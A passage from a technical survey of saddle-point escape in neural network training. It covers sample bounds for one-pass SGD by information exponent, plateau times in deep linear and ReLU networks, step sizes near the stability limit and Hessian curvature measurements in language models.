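Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass training fails if the number of examples is below the lower bound in the next table by a factor that grows with d, however slowly. With a suitable step size, training succeeds if the number of examples is above the upper bound by such a factor.

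| k | Lower bound | Upper bound | Values at d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d | 10⁶ |
| 2 | d log d | d(log d)² | 1.4 × 10⁷ and 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | d² | d²(log d)² | 10¹² and 1.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| any k ≥ 3 | d^(k−1) | d^(k−1)(log d)² | |

They expected the number of training examples actually needed for k = 2 to be of order d log d, and Tan and Vershynin proved an upper bound of that order for φ(z) = |z|.

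For k = 1 and k = 2, the lower bounds cover step sizes up to order 1/d. For k ≥ 3, they cover only step sizes up to order 1/√(nd), where n is the number of examples. For larger steps, up to order 1/d, the same argument gives a lower bound of about d^(k/2) examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound of d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale x.

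The theorems assume that the starting overlap is positive. For even k, this assumption loses no generality, because u and −u give the same labels up to symmetry. For odd k, half of all starting points have a negative overlap, and runs from these points first move towards m = 0.

Once the overlap reaches a fixed value, the rest of training takes only about d examples, whatever k is. For k ≥ 2, the escape uses nearly all the data. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues trained from random starts on 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and the overlap m stayed near 0 for almost all of that training. When they started at an overlap of 0.5 instead, both problems converged quickly and the choice of φ hardly mattered.

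### Why a growth time takes about d examples

When φ(z) = z², the gradient for one example is a multiple of the input a, whose length is about √d. A step therefore moves x by about η along u, but by about η√d perpendicular to u. The perpendicular movement makes x longer, and rescaling x to length 1 shrinks its overlap with u by a fraction of order η²d.

Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping mediocrity*, calculated both effects. Without noise in the labels, one step near m = 0 multiplies the overlap on average by

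1 + 4η − 24η²d.

The overlap grows only if η is below 1/(6d). It grows fastest at η = 1/(12d), by a fraction 1/(6d) per step, so one growth time takes 6d examples.

With a million parameters, the overlap takes ln 500 ≈ 6.2 growth times, or about 37 million examples, to grow from 0.001 to 0.5. With exact gradients, the step size would not have to shrink as d grows. At η = 0.025, each step would multiply the overlap by 1.1, so about 65 steps would be enough.

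Minibatches reduce the number of steps but not the total number of examples. Averaging over B fresh examples divides the squared length of the noise by B, so the step size can be about B times as large. The run then takes 1/B as many steps, each using B times as many examples. This works until B is about d, when the escape again takes on the order of log d steps, each using about d examples.

These figures are consistent with the bound for minibatch noise in the previous section, which depended on d only through logarithms when each example's gradient was smooth. That bound is proportional to σ², the squared length of the noise, and here σ² grows in proportion to d because the noise has about d components of similar size.

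### Where the power k − 1 comes from

For k ≥ 3, the overlap grows more slowly at first. Ignoring noise and rescaling, one step changes it by

m ← m + ηc·m^(k−1)

for some constant c. As at the degenerate saddles discussed earlier, growth from a small start follows a power law: starting from 1/√d, the overlap needs about

d^((k−2)/2)/η steps.

The noise limits η. Along u, each example adds a random push of order η. Over t steps these pushes add up to about η√t, because their signs vary. For the signal to prevail, this sum should not exceed the starting overlap, so η²t can be at most about 1/d. Substituting the number of steps for t gives

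η ≈ d^(−k/2) and t ≈ d^((k−2)/2) · d^(k/2) = d^(k−1).

Rescaling leads to the same limit on η. Each step, rescaling shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d, while the signal increases it by a fraction of about ηm^(k−2). At m = 1/√d, the signal is stronger only if η is below about d^(−k/2).

Escaping a strict saddle takes about d examples per growth time. A degenerate saddle takes d^(k−2) times as many, because growth is slower by a factor of d^((k−2)/2) and the steps are smaller by the same factor. With k = 3 and a million parameters, each factor is 1,000, so the number of examples rises from about 10⁶ to about 10¹².

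Extra noise does not shorten this search, although continual noise did speed up escape from the one-dimensional degenerate saddles discussed earlier. Here, noise alone moves x around the sphere at random, and a random point on the sphere has an overlap of only about 1/√d.

### How much a wider network helps

Arnaboldi and colleagues also asked whether extra neurons reduce the number of training examples that phase retrieval needs. Their network averages the squared outputs of p neurons, each with its own weight vector of fixed length. They tracked the p overlaps between the neurons and u and the p(p − 1)/2 overlaps between pairs of neurons, rather than all pd weights. As d grows, these overlaps follow ordinary differential equations in which the noise enters only through its average effect. Near the start, each neuron's overlap with u grows exponentially and independently of the others.

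They define escape as a set relative fall in the excess loss, which is the expected loss minus the part that label noise makes unavoidable. A fall of one quarter corresponds to an overlap of 0.5 for a single neuron. With the best step size for each width, their formula for the number of examples becomes approximately

(d/4) · (2 + s² + 2/p + 8/p²) · ln[d(p + 1)/(8p)],

where s² is the variance of the label noise. With a million input dimensions and no label noise, this gives:

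| Neurons p | Examples needed to escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37 million |
| 2 | 15 million |
| 10 | 6.7 million |
| very many | 5.9 million |

Most of the gain comes from the first few neurons. For large d, the total gain approaches (12 + s²)/(2 + s²), which is 6 without label noise and about 4.3 when s² = 1. Width therefore changes the constant but not the d log d scaling. A wider network also needs more computation, because every step updates all p neurons. Ten neurons need less than a fifth as many examples as one neuron, but nearly twice as many neuron updates.

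The formula averages the squared starting overlap before taking the logarithm. Averaging the escape time over random starts gives a slightly higher figure. For one neuron, the difference is about 3.8d examples, or about a tenth of the total when d is one million.

Simulations of one-pass training agreed well with both versions. At d = 3,000, adding random fluctuations to the differential equations reproduced the spread between runs but hardly changed the escape time. Also training the output weights made little difference to the escape in networks of 20 and 50 neurons, although the runs differed afterwards.

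### Changing the loss or using each example twice

One-pass training uses more data than the problem requires. For phase retrieval, a number of examples proportional to d is enough in principle, and the gap is much wider for larger k. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) reviews several ways to narrow this gap. One is to smooth the loss by averaging it over nearby parameters, which reduces the number of examples needed from d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2). No method that uses the labels only through their correlation with functions of the input can do better.

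Another way is to transform the labels. For φ(z) = z³ − 3z, squaring every label lowers k from 3 to 2, and cubing every label lowers it to 1. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that it is 2 for even polynomials φ and 1 for all other polynomials. Labels can be transformed explicitly by choosing a different loss, but taking two gradient steps on the same example has a similar effect.

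The first of the two steps moves x by an amount proportional to ηya. Because a·a is about d, this changes the model's internal value a·x by an amount proportional to ηdy. The gradient at the second step then depends on the label y both directly and through the shifted value of a·x. Expanding this gradient in powers of ηdy produces terms with y², y³ and so on, which act as transformed labels.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) used this mechanism to show that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial φ from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) found that a network trained by reusing batches of size proportional to d can learn some features in two steps, while a single pass over the data needs a number of steps that grows with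 d to learn the same features.

However, the first step must be large. Tsiolis and colleagues proved that for z³ − 3z and a suitable network, the number of examples is of order

d/(ηd)²

up to logarithmic factors, as long as this lies between d and d². Here η is the size of the first step only. With a million parameters, a first step of 10⁻⁶ brings the cost down to about 10⁶ examples, while a first step of 10⁻⁹ leaves it at 10¹². This may explain why the best known bounds for full-batch gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though it reuses all the data all the time: its steps are infinitely small.

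The same team achieved a similar reduction by updating a network's output weight just before its hidden weights, on the same example. This squares the label and, if the first update is large enough, reduces the number of examples needed for z³ − 3z from d² to about d.

*Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes another option, which is to train very wide networks with noisy gradient descent. These networks can learn from the smallest possible amount of data, but they need exponential memory or running time.

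### Removing the logarithm at a strict saddle

Transforming the labels does not remove the log d from phase retrieval. Since z² is even, its generative exponent is 2, so no transformation can turn the strict saddle into a slope. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, therefore studied gradient descent that uses all n examples at every step.

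Their first result is negative. They took the loss −y(a·x)², averaged over the examples, and ran gradient flow on the sphere. This is the power method on the matrix

(2/n)(y₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + y_n a_n a_nᵀ).

The expected matrix has eigenvalue 6 along u and 2 in all other directions, so with a large sample, gradient flow would lead x to u. But a single example with label y can contribute an eigenvalue of about 2yd/n, and the largest of the n labels is about 2 ln n, so the largest such eigenvalue exceeds 6 when n is far below d log d. Gradient flow then converges to a direction nearly orthogonal to u, and running it longer does not help.

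The remedy is to replace φ(z) = z² with a version that levels off at a constant M, so no label can be very large. The team proved that, with this change, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for full-batch training. One-pass training still needs d log d examples for the same φ at step sizes up to order 1/d, because k is still 2. In an earlier result for wide networks, full-batch training also needed only about 2d examples, but that result did not establish whether the reduction came from the width or from reusing the data.

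Kovačević and colleagues also showed that ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, starting from very small parameters, comes close to u within a number of steps proportional to log d, after which its error shrinks geometrically. Reusing examples therefore removes the logarithm from the number of examples but not from the number of steps.

The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times M⁴d, and M must be large, so at realistic sizes it may require more than d log d examples. In the team's simulations with M = 8, ten examples per dimension were enough to reach a squared overlap of 0.5, and the number of steps grew in proportion to log d.

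## Do the saddle points of neural networks fit the theory?

Many saddle points of neural networks fit the theory, but some important ones do not. A linear network with two layers of weights has only strict saddles. With three or more layers, the point where all the weights are zero is degenerate, and the time to leave it grows as a power of the inverse of the initial weight scale, rather than as the logarithm of that inverse. ReLU networks lack the smooth Hessian that the proofs require, and large training runs often use step sizes above the theorems' limit. In most of these cases, the iterates still move away from the saddle exponentially fast along directions of negative curvature, but the theorems' guarantees for whole runs no longer apply.

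In this section, the escape time is how long weights that start small take to reach a fixed size. Time is continuous unless stated in steps, and one unit corresponds to 1/η steps.

### Counting the weights that are zero

The simplest deep network is a chain of L weights, which multiplies its input x by the product P = w₁w₂⋯w_L. If the target is sx with s > 0, and the average of x² is 1, the loss is ½(P − s)². Its derivatives are

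∂f/∂w_i = (P − s)P_i

∂²f/∂w_i² = P_i²

∂²f/∂w_i∂w_j = P_iP_j + (P − s)P_ij,

where P_i is the product of all the weights except w_i, and P_ij leaves out w_j as well. The number of zero weights determines the type of point:

- With one zero weight, the derivative along that weight is −s times the product of the others. The point is not stationary.
- With two zero weights, all first derivatives vanish. The Hessian entry that links the two is −sc, where c is the product of the remaining weights (or 1 if there are none). The nonzero eigenvalues are sc and −sc, so the saddle is strict, with γ = s|c|.
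- With three or more zero weights, all first and second derivatives vanish. The loss still falls if the weights move so that P becomes positive, so the saddle is degenerate.

A chain of two weights therefore has only one saddle, a strict one at the origin. In any longer chain, the origin is degenerate.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the same for linear networks whose layers are matrices of any width, under mild conditions on the data. With squared error, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. With two weight layers, all the saddles are strict. With more, some have no negative eigenvalue. (Kawaguchi counts the input as a layer, so "three-layer" in his paper means two layers of weights.)

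He also showed that a saddle of a deeper network is strict if the product of the matrices between the first and the last has the highest rank that the layer widths allow. In a chain, this condition means that no middle weight is zero. The condition isn't necessary, since the chain of three has a strict saddle at (0, 0, c), where the middle weight is zero.

Those points also reveal a weakness in the definition of approximate stationarity. They form a line through the origin, and their negative curvature s|c| shrinks to zero as c approaches zero. With s = 1 and a curvature threshold of 0.01, every point on the line with |c| < 0.01 counts as second-order stationary, although the network's output there is zero and it has learned nothing. A run can therefore end at one of these points and still satisfy a theorem that guarantees a second-order stationary point.

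Kawaguchi extended his result to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network switches on at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. The average output is then that of a linear network. In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are active, so this extension is weak evidence about real networks.

### How long the first plateau lasts

The chain also shows how long a run stays near each kind of point. Suppose b weights start at a small value w₀, while the others have a fixed product c > 0. As long as P is small, each small weight w obeys

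w′ = sc·w^(b−1).

For sc = 1, growing from w₀ to 0.1 takes the following times.

| Small weights b | Point where they are zero | Escape time | w₀ = 0.01 | w₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not stationary | 0.1 − w₀ | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | strict saddle | ln(0.1/w₀) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | degenerate saddle | 1/w₀ − 10 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | degenerate saddle | ½(1/w₀² − 100) | 4,950 | about 500,000 |

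In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese proved that the same law holds for deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. They consider gradient flow on squared error for a network with a single output y. The first b layers start at scale w₀ and the others at a scale of order one. Let C be the length of the average of yx, which measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. Up to constant factors, the escape time is

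- 1/C for b = 1
- (1/C) ln(1/w₀) for b = 2
- (1/C) w₀^(−(b−2)) for b ≥ 3.

The total number of layers affects only the constant factor. A deep network leaves its first plateau in logarithmic time if just two of its layers start small, but if every layer starts small, b equals the network's full depth.

The proof has to show that a nonlinear network behaves like a chain whose small weights stay equal. Near zero, the activation function is almost linear, so the output is nearly the product of the layers. In a linear network, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers constant. With a smooth activation φ, this difference changes only through the quantity zφ′(z) − φ(z), which for tanh is about −⅔z³ near zero. At z = 0.1 its magnitude is less than 0.001, so the small layers grow together until the escape.

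The theorem requires the initial output to correlate positively with the target, which is true of at most half of all starts if the random weights are symmetric around zero. It also requires the correlation C to be nonzero, so it does not apply when the target is z² and the inputs are Gaussian, as in phase retrieval, because C is then zero.

### A logarithm of the starting scale

For b = 2, the escape time depends logarithmically on the starting scale w₀ rather than on the dimension d. In the quadratic calculation, d entered through the share of a random kick that lies along the unstable direction. Here, w₀ already measures how strongly each small layer transmits the relevant signal, so d matters only if w₀ or the constant factors depend on it.

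A network with D inputs, N hidden neurons and one output shows how the two logarithms are related. It has N(D + 1) weights. Take the activation's slope at zero to be 1. Near the origin, the loss is then a constant minus C·(u·v), where v holds the N output weights and u holds the component of each neuron's input weights along the average of yx. The Hessian has N eigenvalues equal to −C, another N equal to C, and zeros elsewhere. So one direction in every D + 1 is unstable, and for a random start of fixed total length the dimension term ½ ln(d/k) is

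½ ln(D + 1).

For images with 784 pixels, this adds 3.3 growth times to the escape time, however many neurons the network has. In a network with a million parameters, a saddle with a single unstable direction would add 6.9 growth times. Widening the network does not delay the escape because the number of unstable directions grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

A dependence of w₀ on dimension slows escape much more when three or more layers start small. With w₀ proportional to 1/√d, the escape time grows as √d for three small layers and as d for four, as in the earlier comparison of degenerate saddles.

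Rawal and DeWeese tested the law by using the smallest starting scale to fix its unknown constant, then predicting the escape times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with simulated gradient flow for b from 1 to 6. They also agreed closely on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for b from 2 to 5, where one MNIST setting fixed the constant for each b. Agreement was similar with ordinary gradient descent and with minibatches.

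They also varied the target. When it combined several features, predictions based on C were off by 0.8% on average, while three measures that ignored the features' directions were off by 38% to 49%. Features that pull the weights in opposite directions cancel in C and lengthen the plateau, even if each is strong on its own.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no Taylor expansion at the origin, because the ReLU has a corner there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) uses a scaling property instead. Near the origin, multiplying all the weights by a positive factor λ multiplies the change in the loss from its value at the origin by approximately λ^L, where L is again the number of weight layers.

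The analysis uses escape directions in place of unstable eigenvectors. Along an escape direction, the negative gradient points straight outward, so the weights grow without changing direction. Weights that start along one grow exponentially for L = 2. For L > 2, the time to escape is of order w₀^(−(L−2)), where w₀ is now the length of the whole weight vector. The same law holds for smooth networks in which every layer starts small.

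With two layers, the loss near the origin has constant second derivatives along each ray, but they differ between rays. The function of Davis and Drusvyatskiy that traps a whole cone of starting points has the same property, and a single ReLU neuron can trap runs in a similar way. Let the neuron output v·max(w, 0) for the input 1, with target 1. Near the origin the loss is about ½ − v·max(w, 0), so for positive w gradient flow obeys

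w′ = v and v′ = w.

The sum w + v grows exponentially, as at any strict saddle. But if it starts negative, it becomes more negative and pushes w down to zero, where the neuron switches off and stops learning because its gradient vanishes. Neurons that start with negative w are switched off from the beginning. Together, these two groups of starts make up five eighths of all directions. Longer training does not shrink this region, and a small kick does not help a neuron well inside it, because the gradient is zero all around. If the neuron were linear, only the starts with w + v = 0 would fail to escape.

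Wide networks largely avoid this problem. Near the origin the neurons develop independently, and only one needs to escape for the plateau to end. The chance that all N neurons fail to escape is (5/8)^N, which is 0.9% for ten neurons and less than one in ten billion for fifty. So two-layer ReLU networks can still leave the origin exponentially fast, although the proof based on a smooth Hessian does not apply to them.

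Bantzis and colleagues also proved that the later layers are close to rank one along the fastest escape direction. In layer ℓ, the second-largest singular value is smaller than the largest by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). The first layers need not be close to rank one, and the paper gives a small dataset for which the first layer has rank two. After the escape, most layers therefore transmit roughly one signal, and their remaining directions stay near zero. They conjecture that the run then approaches another saddle, where a second signal has to grow.

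### From one saddle to the next

Deep linear networks show this sequence most clearly. The target is a matrix, and each of its singular values s is the strength of one feature. Corlouer and colleagues build on a known result for gradient flow. If the layers are balanced and aligned with the features, the network's strength w along each feature evolves separately:

w′ = L(s − w)w^(2(L−1)/L).

For two layers this is w′ = 2(s − w)w, the equation of logistic growth. A feature reaches half its final strength s at time (1/(2s)) ln(s/w(0) − 1). With w(0) = 10⁻⁶ and features of strength 2, 1 and 0.5, these times are 3.6, 6.9 and 13.1. Between these times the loss is nearly flat, because training is near a strict saddle whose negative curvature has magnitude equal to the strength of the strongest feature not yet learned.

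Here all the features grow from the beginning, at different rates, so the delays do not multiply as they do in Du and colleagues' chain of saddles. By the time the first feature is learned, the second has already grown by a factor of more than a thousand. The total time depends only on the weakest feature.

With more layers, the escape time grows as a power of the inverse of w's starting value, rather than logarithmically. If six layers each have a weight of 0.1 along the feature, w still starts at 10⁻⁶, but a feature of strength 1 takes about 2,500 units of time instead of 6.9. Every later saddle is degenerate too, because the next feature is still weak in all six layers.

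Minibatch noise does not start the growth of a slow feature. In the stochastic model of Corlouer and colleagues, the noise along a feature of strength w in an L-layer network has a standard deviation proportional to w^(2(L−1)/L) near the saddle. This is w for two layers and w^(5/3) for six, so in a deep network the noise shrinks faster than the feature itself as w approaches zero. Label errors add noise, but this noise is multiplied by the same factor.

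In the team's simulations, the model learned features in the same order as actual stochastic gradient descent, but it learned all of them in about 30 units of time, while stochastic gradient descent took about 200. Estimates of plateau length from continuous-time models of minibatch noise therefore need checking against discrete runs.

### Step sizes near the stability limit

The proof of Jin and colleagues uses the step size η = 1/ℓ, so ηλ is at most 1 for any curvature λ. In practical training, ηλ often exceeds 1. On a quadratic loss, if ηλ exceeds 2 along some direction, the growth factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, and the iterate oscillates along that direction with growing amplitude.

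Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent tends to reach this limit by itself, as Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. The largest Hessian eigenvalue λ₁ rises until ηλ₁ is about 2, then oscillates around that level. In later work, Cohen found the same for Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's step by the root of a running average of its squared gradients. For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled coordinates.

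Meterez and colleagues looked for the stability limit in a language model with 150 million parameters, which they trained on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. From saved checkpoints, they continued training on a local quadratic approximation of the loss, using larger and smaller step sizes and batches. Most of the training was within a factor of two of the limit. Curvature set the limit for batches of 1,024, and minibatch noise set it for smaller batches.

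Much of the exponential-growth picture survives at such step sizes. On a quadratic loss, the other directions still do not affect the unstable one, and a larger step even shortens the escape. At ηλ₁ = 2, the growth time is

1/(ηγ) = λ₁/(2γ) steps,

so only the ratio of the strongest upward curvature to the negative curvature matters. If γ is a hundredth of λ₁, the growth time is 50 steps.

The argument that compares two copies of a run also partly holds. Its induction requires that no direction amplify a disturbance faster than the unstable direction does, which is true until ηλ₁ reaches 2 + ηγ.

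The guaranteed fall in the loss shrinks to zero as ηℓ approaches 2. One step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ½ηℓ)‖∇f‖², so raising ηℓ from 1 to 1.9 at the same η cuts the guarantee to a tenth. Without this guarantee, the proof can't show that a stuck run stays in a small region or use the falls in the loss to limit how many saddles the run meets.

Slightly above the limit, the oscillation can also grow faster than the unstable component. With λ₁ = 100γ and ηλ₁ = 2.1, the oscillation grows by 10% per step and the unstable component by only 2.1%. On real losses the oscillation does not grow forever. Meterez and colleagues cite work that attributes this to the cubic term of the loss, which pushes the iterate back towards lower curvature. The escape theorems do not account for this movement.

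### Where negative curvature comes from

The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two matrices. The first, the Gauss–Newton matrix, describes how the loss would curve if the network's outputs depended linearly on its weights. For squared error and cross-entropy, it has no negative eigenvalues. The second contains the second derivatives of the outputs, weighted by the slope of the loss with respect to those outputs, which for squared error is the prediction error. All negative curvature comes from this second matrix, so the negative curvature tends to weaken as the network fits its data better.

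*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicts that the Hessian's negative eigenvalues are on average proportional to the training loss, and its experiments found a linear relationship between the loss and the sum of these eigenvalues.

The same paper addresses an older puzzle. Studies by Sagun and colleagues in 2017 and Ghorbani and colleagues in 2019 had found small negative eigenvalues even where the training loss was small, which suggested that training had ended at a saddle. But negative curvature can appear close to a minimum with no saddle anywhere. Take

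f(a, u) = ½a²(2 + cos u).

Every point with a = 0 is a minimum, and there are no other stationary points. Yet at a = 0.1 and u = 0, the curvature along u is −0.005. Both this curvature and the loss go to zero as a does. Negative Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training therefore don't prove that the run is stuck at a saddle.

*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) reports that, at the end of training, the negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. As the researchers added weights, the number of large positive eigenvalues stayed the same, and so did the proportion of negative ones. If the share of directions with the strongest negative curvature also stays constant, the ratio d/k in the dimension term does not grow, and larger networks do not take longer to escape. The study did not report that share separately.

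### How far the quadratic approximation holds

An escape stays exponential only while the negative curvature lasts. If γ is a thousandth of λ₁ and ηλ₁ = 2, one growth time is 500 steps. The million-parameter escape in the quadratic calculation took 13.8 growth times, which would be about 6,900 steps here.

Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, tracked curvature through a run of 10,000 steps on a network with 3.3 million parameters. They found the direction of strongest upward curvature at several moments, and the loss stayed strongly curved along each direction for the rest of the run. But the loss curved upward at many other times along the direction that had the most negative curvature at step 2,500. This could mean that the negative curvature disappears too early for an exponential escape, but it could equally mean that the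 run had escaped along that direction and reached the valley beyond.

They also compared the true loss along each eigenvector with its quadratic approximation. Along the direction of strongest upward curvature, the approximation was acceptable for all the step sizes they tried. Along the direction of strongest downward curvature, it failed once the step size exceeded about 0.05. The optimiser's actual steps were much smaller than 0.1, and the team judged the approximation correct at that scale. But an escape takes many steps, so the approximation has to hold over the total displacement, which can be far larger than one step.

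Beyond that range, negative curvature is a poor predictor of the best step size. For positive eigenvalues, the best step size was close to 1/λ, as on a quadratic. Dauphin and colleagues had recommended 1/|λ| for negative eigenvalues, but Alain and colleagues found almost no relation between those eigenvalues and the best step size.

### Negative curvature in language models

The recent measurements cover much larger models. Meterez and colleagues estimated the spectrum of their language model from 1,200 Hessian-vector products, enough to resolve eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest. In Adam's rescaled coordinates, the most negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the most positive ones for batches of 64, and significantly larger for batches of 1,024.

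The quadratic calculation implies that directions like these can't delay training for long. If ηλ₁ is near 2 and γ is at least as large as λ₁, the unstable component at least triples at every step, so with a million parameters it takes about six steps to grow by a factor of √d = 1,000. The eigenvalues are probably this large because of Adam's rescaling. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in one type of layer, and the team suspects that neurons that are almost never active are the cause. Such a neuron has had a gradient near zero for a long time, so Adam divides its step by a tiny number, which inflates the measured curvature. Once the neuron becomes active again, the running average of its squared gradients rises and the inflation disappears.

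Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They interpret this as a sign that steep descent was still available on the Wikipedia dataset they used. They call the result only indicative because they did not know the model's training data, and they ran just ten iterations of the estimation method. A model that has finished training on other text need not be near a stationary point of the loss on this dataset, so we can learn little from the result about saddles in the model's own training.

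### Do saddles slow training down?

On one view, the saddle points of neural networks do fit the theory, and better use of negative curvature would speed up training. The plateaus of networks with small starting weights are direct evidence, since the theory predicts both that they occur and how long they last. Alain and colleagues found that the best possible step along a single eigenvector lowered the loss most when the curvature was negative. This potential gain stayed about the same throughout training, which they took as a sign that current optimisers exploit negative curvature poorly. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) likewise reports substantial reductions in the loss along directions of negative curvature after training had finished. For language models, *WinQ* (2026) proposes a way to speed up training around saddle points during quantization-aware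 training, which prepares a model for low-precision weights.

The opposing view is that training is slow mainly because of long, shallow valleys. At ηλ₁ = 2, a displacement along a direction of weak positive curvature λ takes about λ₁/(2λ) steps to shrink by a factor of e, and a displacement along equally weak negative curvature takes just as long to grow by that factor. There are also many more directions of weak positive curvature. Among the eigenvectors that Alain and colleagues computed, the possible reduction in loss was larger per direction along negative curvature, but the total was larger along positive curvature because there were more such directions.

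*On the Convex Behavior of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) supports this view by reporting that the loss seldom curves downward along the gradient during training. A run leaving a saddle should eventually show such curvature, because its gradient lines up with the unstable direction. But this test can miss an escape, since the curvature along the gradient weights the squared displacement along each eigenvector by the cube of its eigenvalue. If λ₁ = 100γ, an oscillation along the steepest direction hides the escape even when it is only a thousandth as large as the displacement along the unstable direction. Training near the stability limit produces such oscillations.

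The language-model experiments by Meterez and colleagues are stronger evidence. Their quadratic approximation uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, so it contains no negative curvature. Starting from the checkpoint at 90% of training, it predicted the fall in the loss to within a tenth for another 8% to 10% of the training budget. Negative curvature therefore had little influence on how fast the loss fell late in that run. The approximation was poor, however, when the step size was held constant instead of decreasing during training.

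During the first half of training, the fixed quadratic approximation never held for more than 2% of the training budget. It may have failed because it has no negative curvature, but any other change in the network that it leaves out could also be the reason. An approximation that kept the cross-entropy loss and made only the network's outputs linear also has no negative curvature, and it also failed early in training.

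The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the clearest plateaus occur early in the training of multilayer networks with small initial weights, while the best evidence against saddles comes from late in the training of a network with ordinary initial weights. Settling the question for the early training of large models would require tracking the iterate's component along the most negative eigenvector through a plateau and checking whether it grows by a factor of about 1 + ηγ per step. Alain et al. and Meterez et al. measured the curvatures but not this growth.
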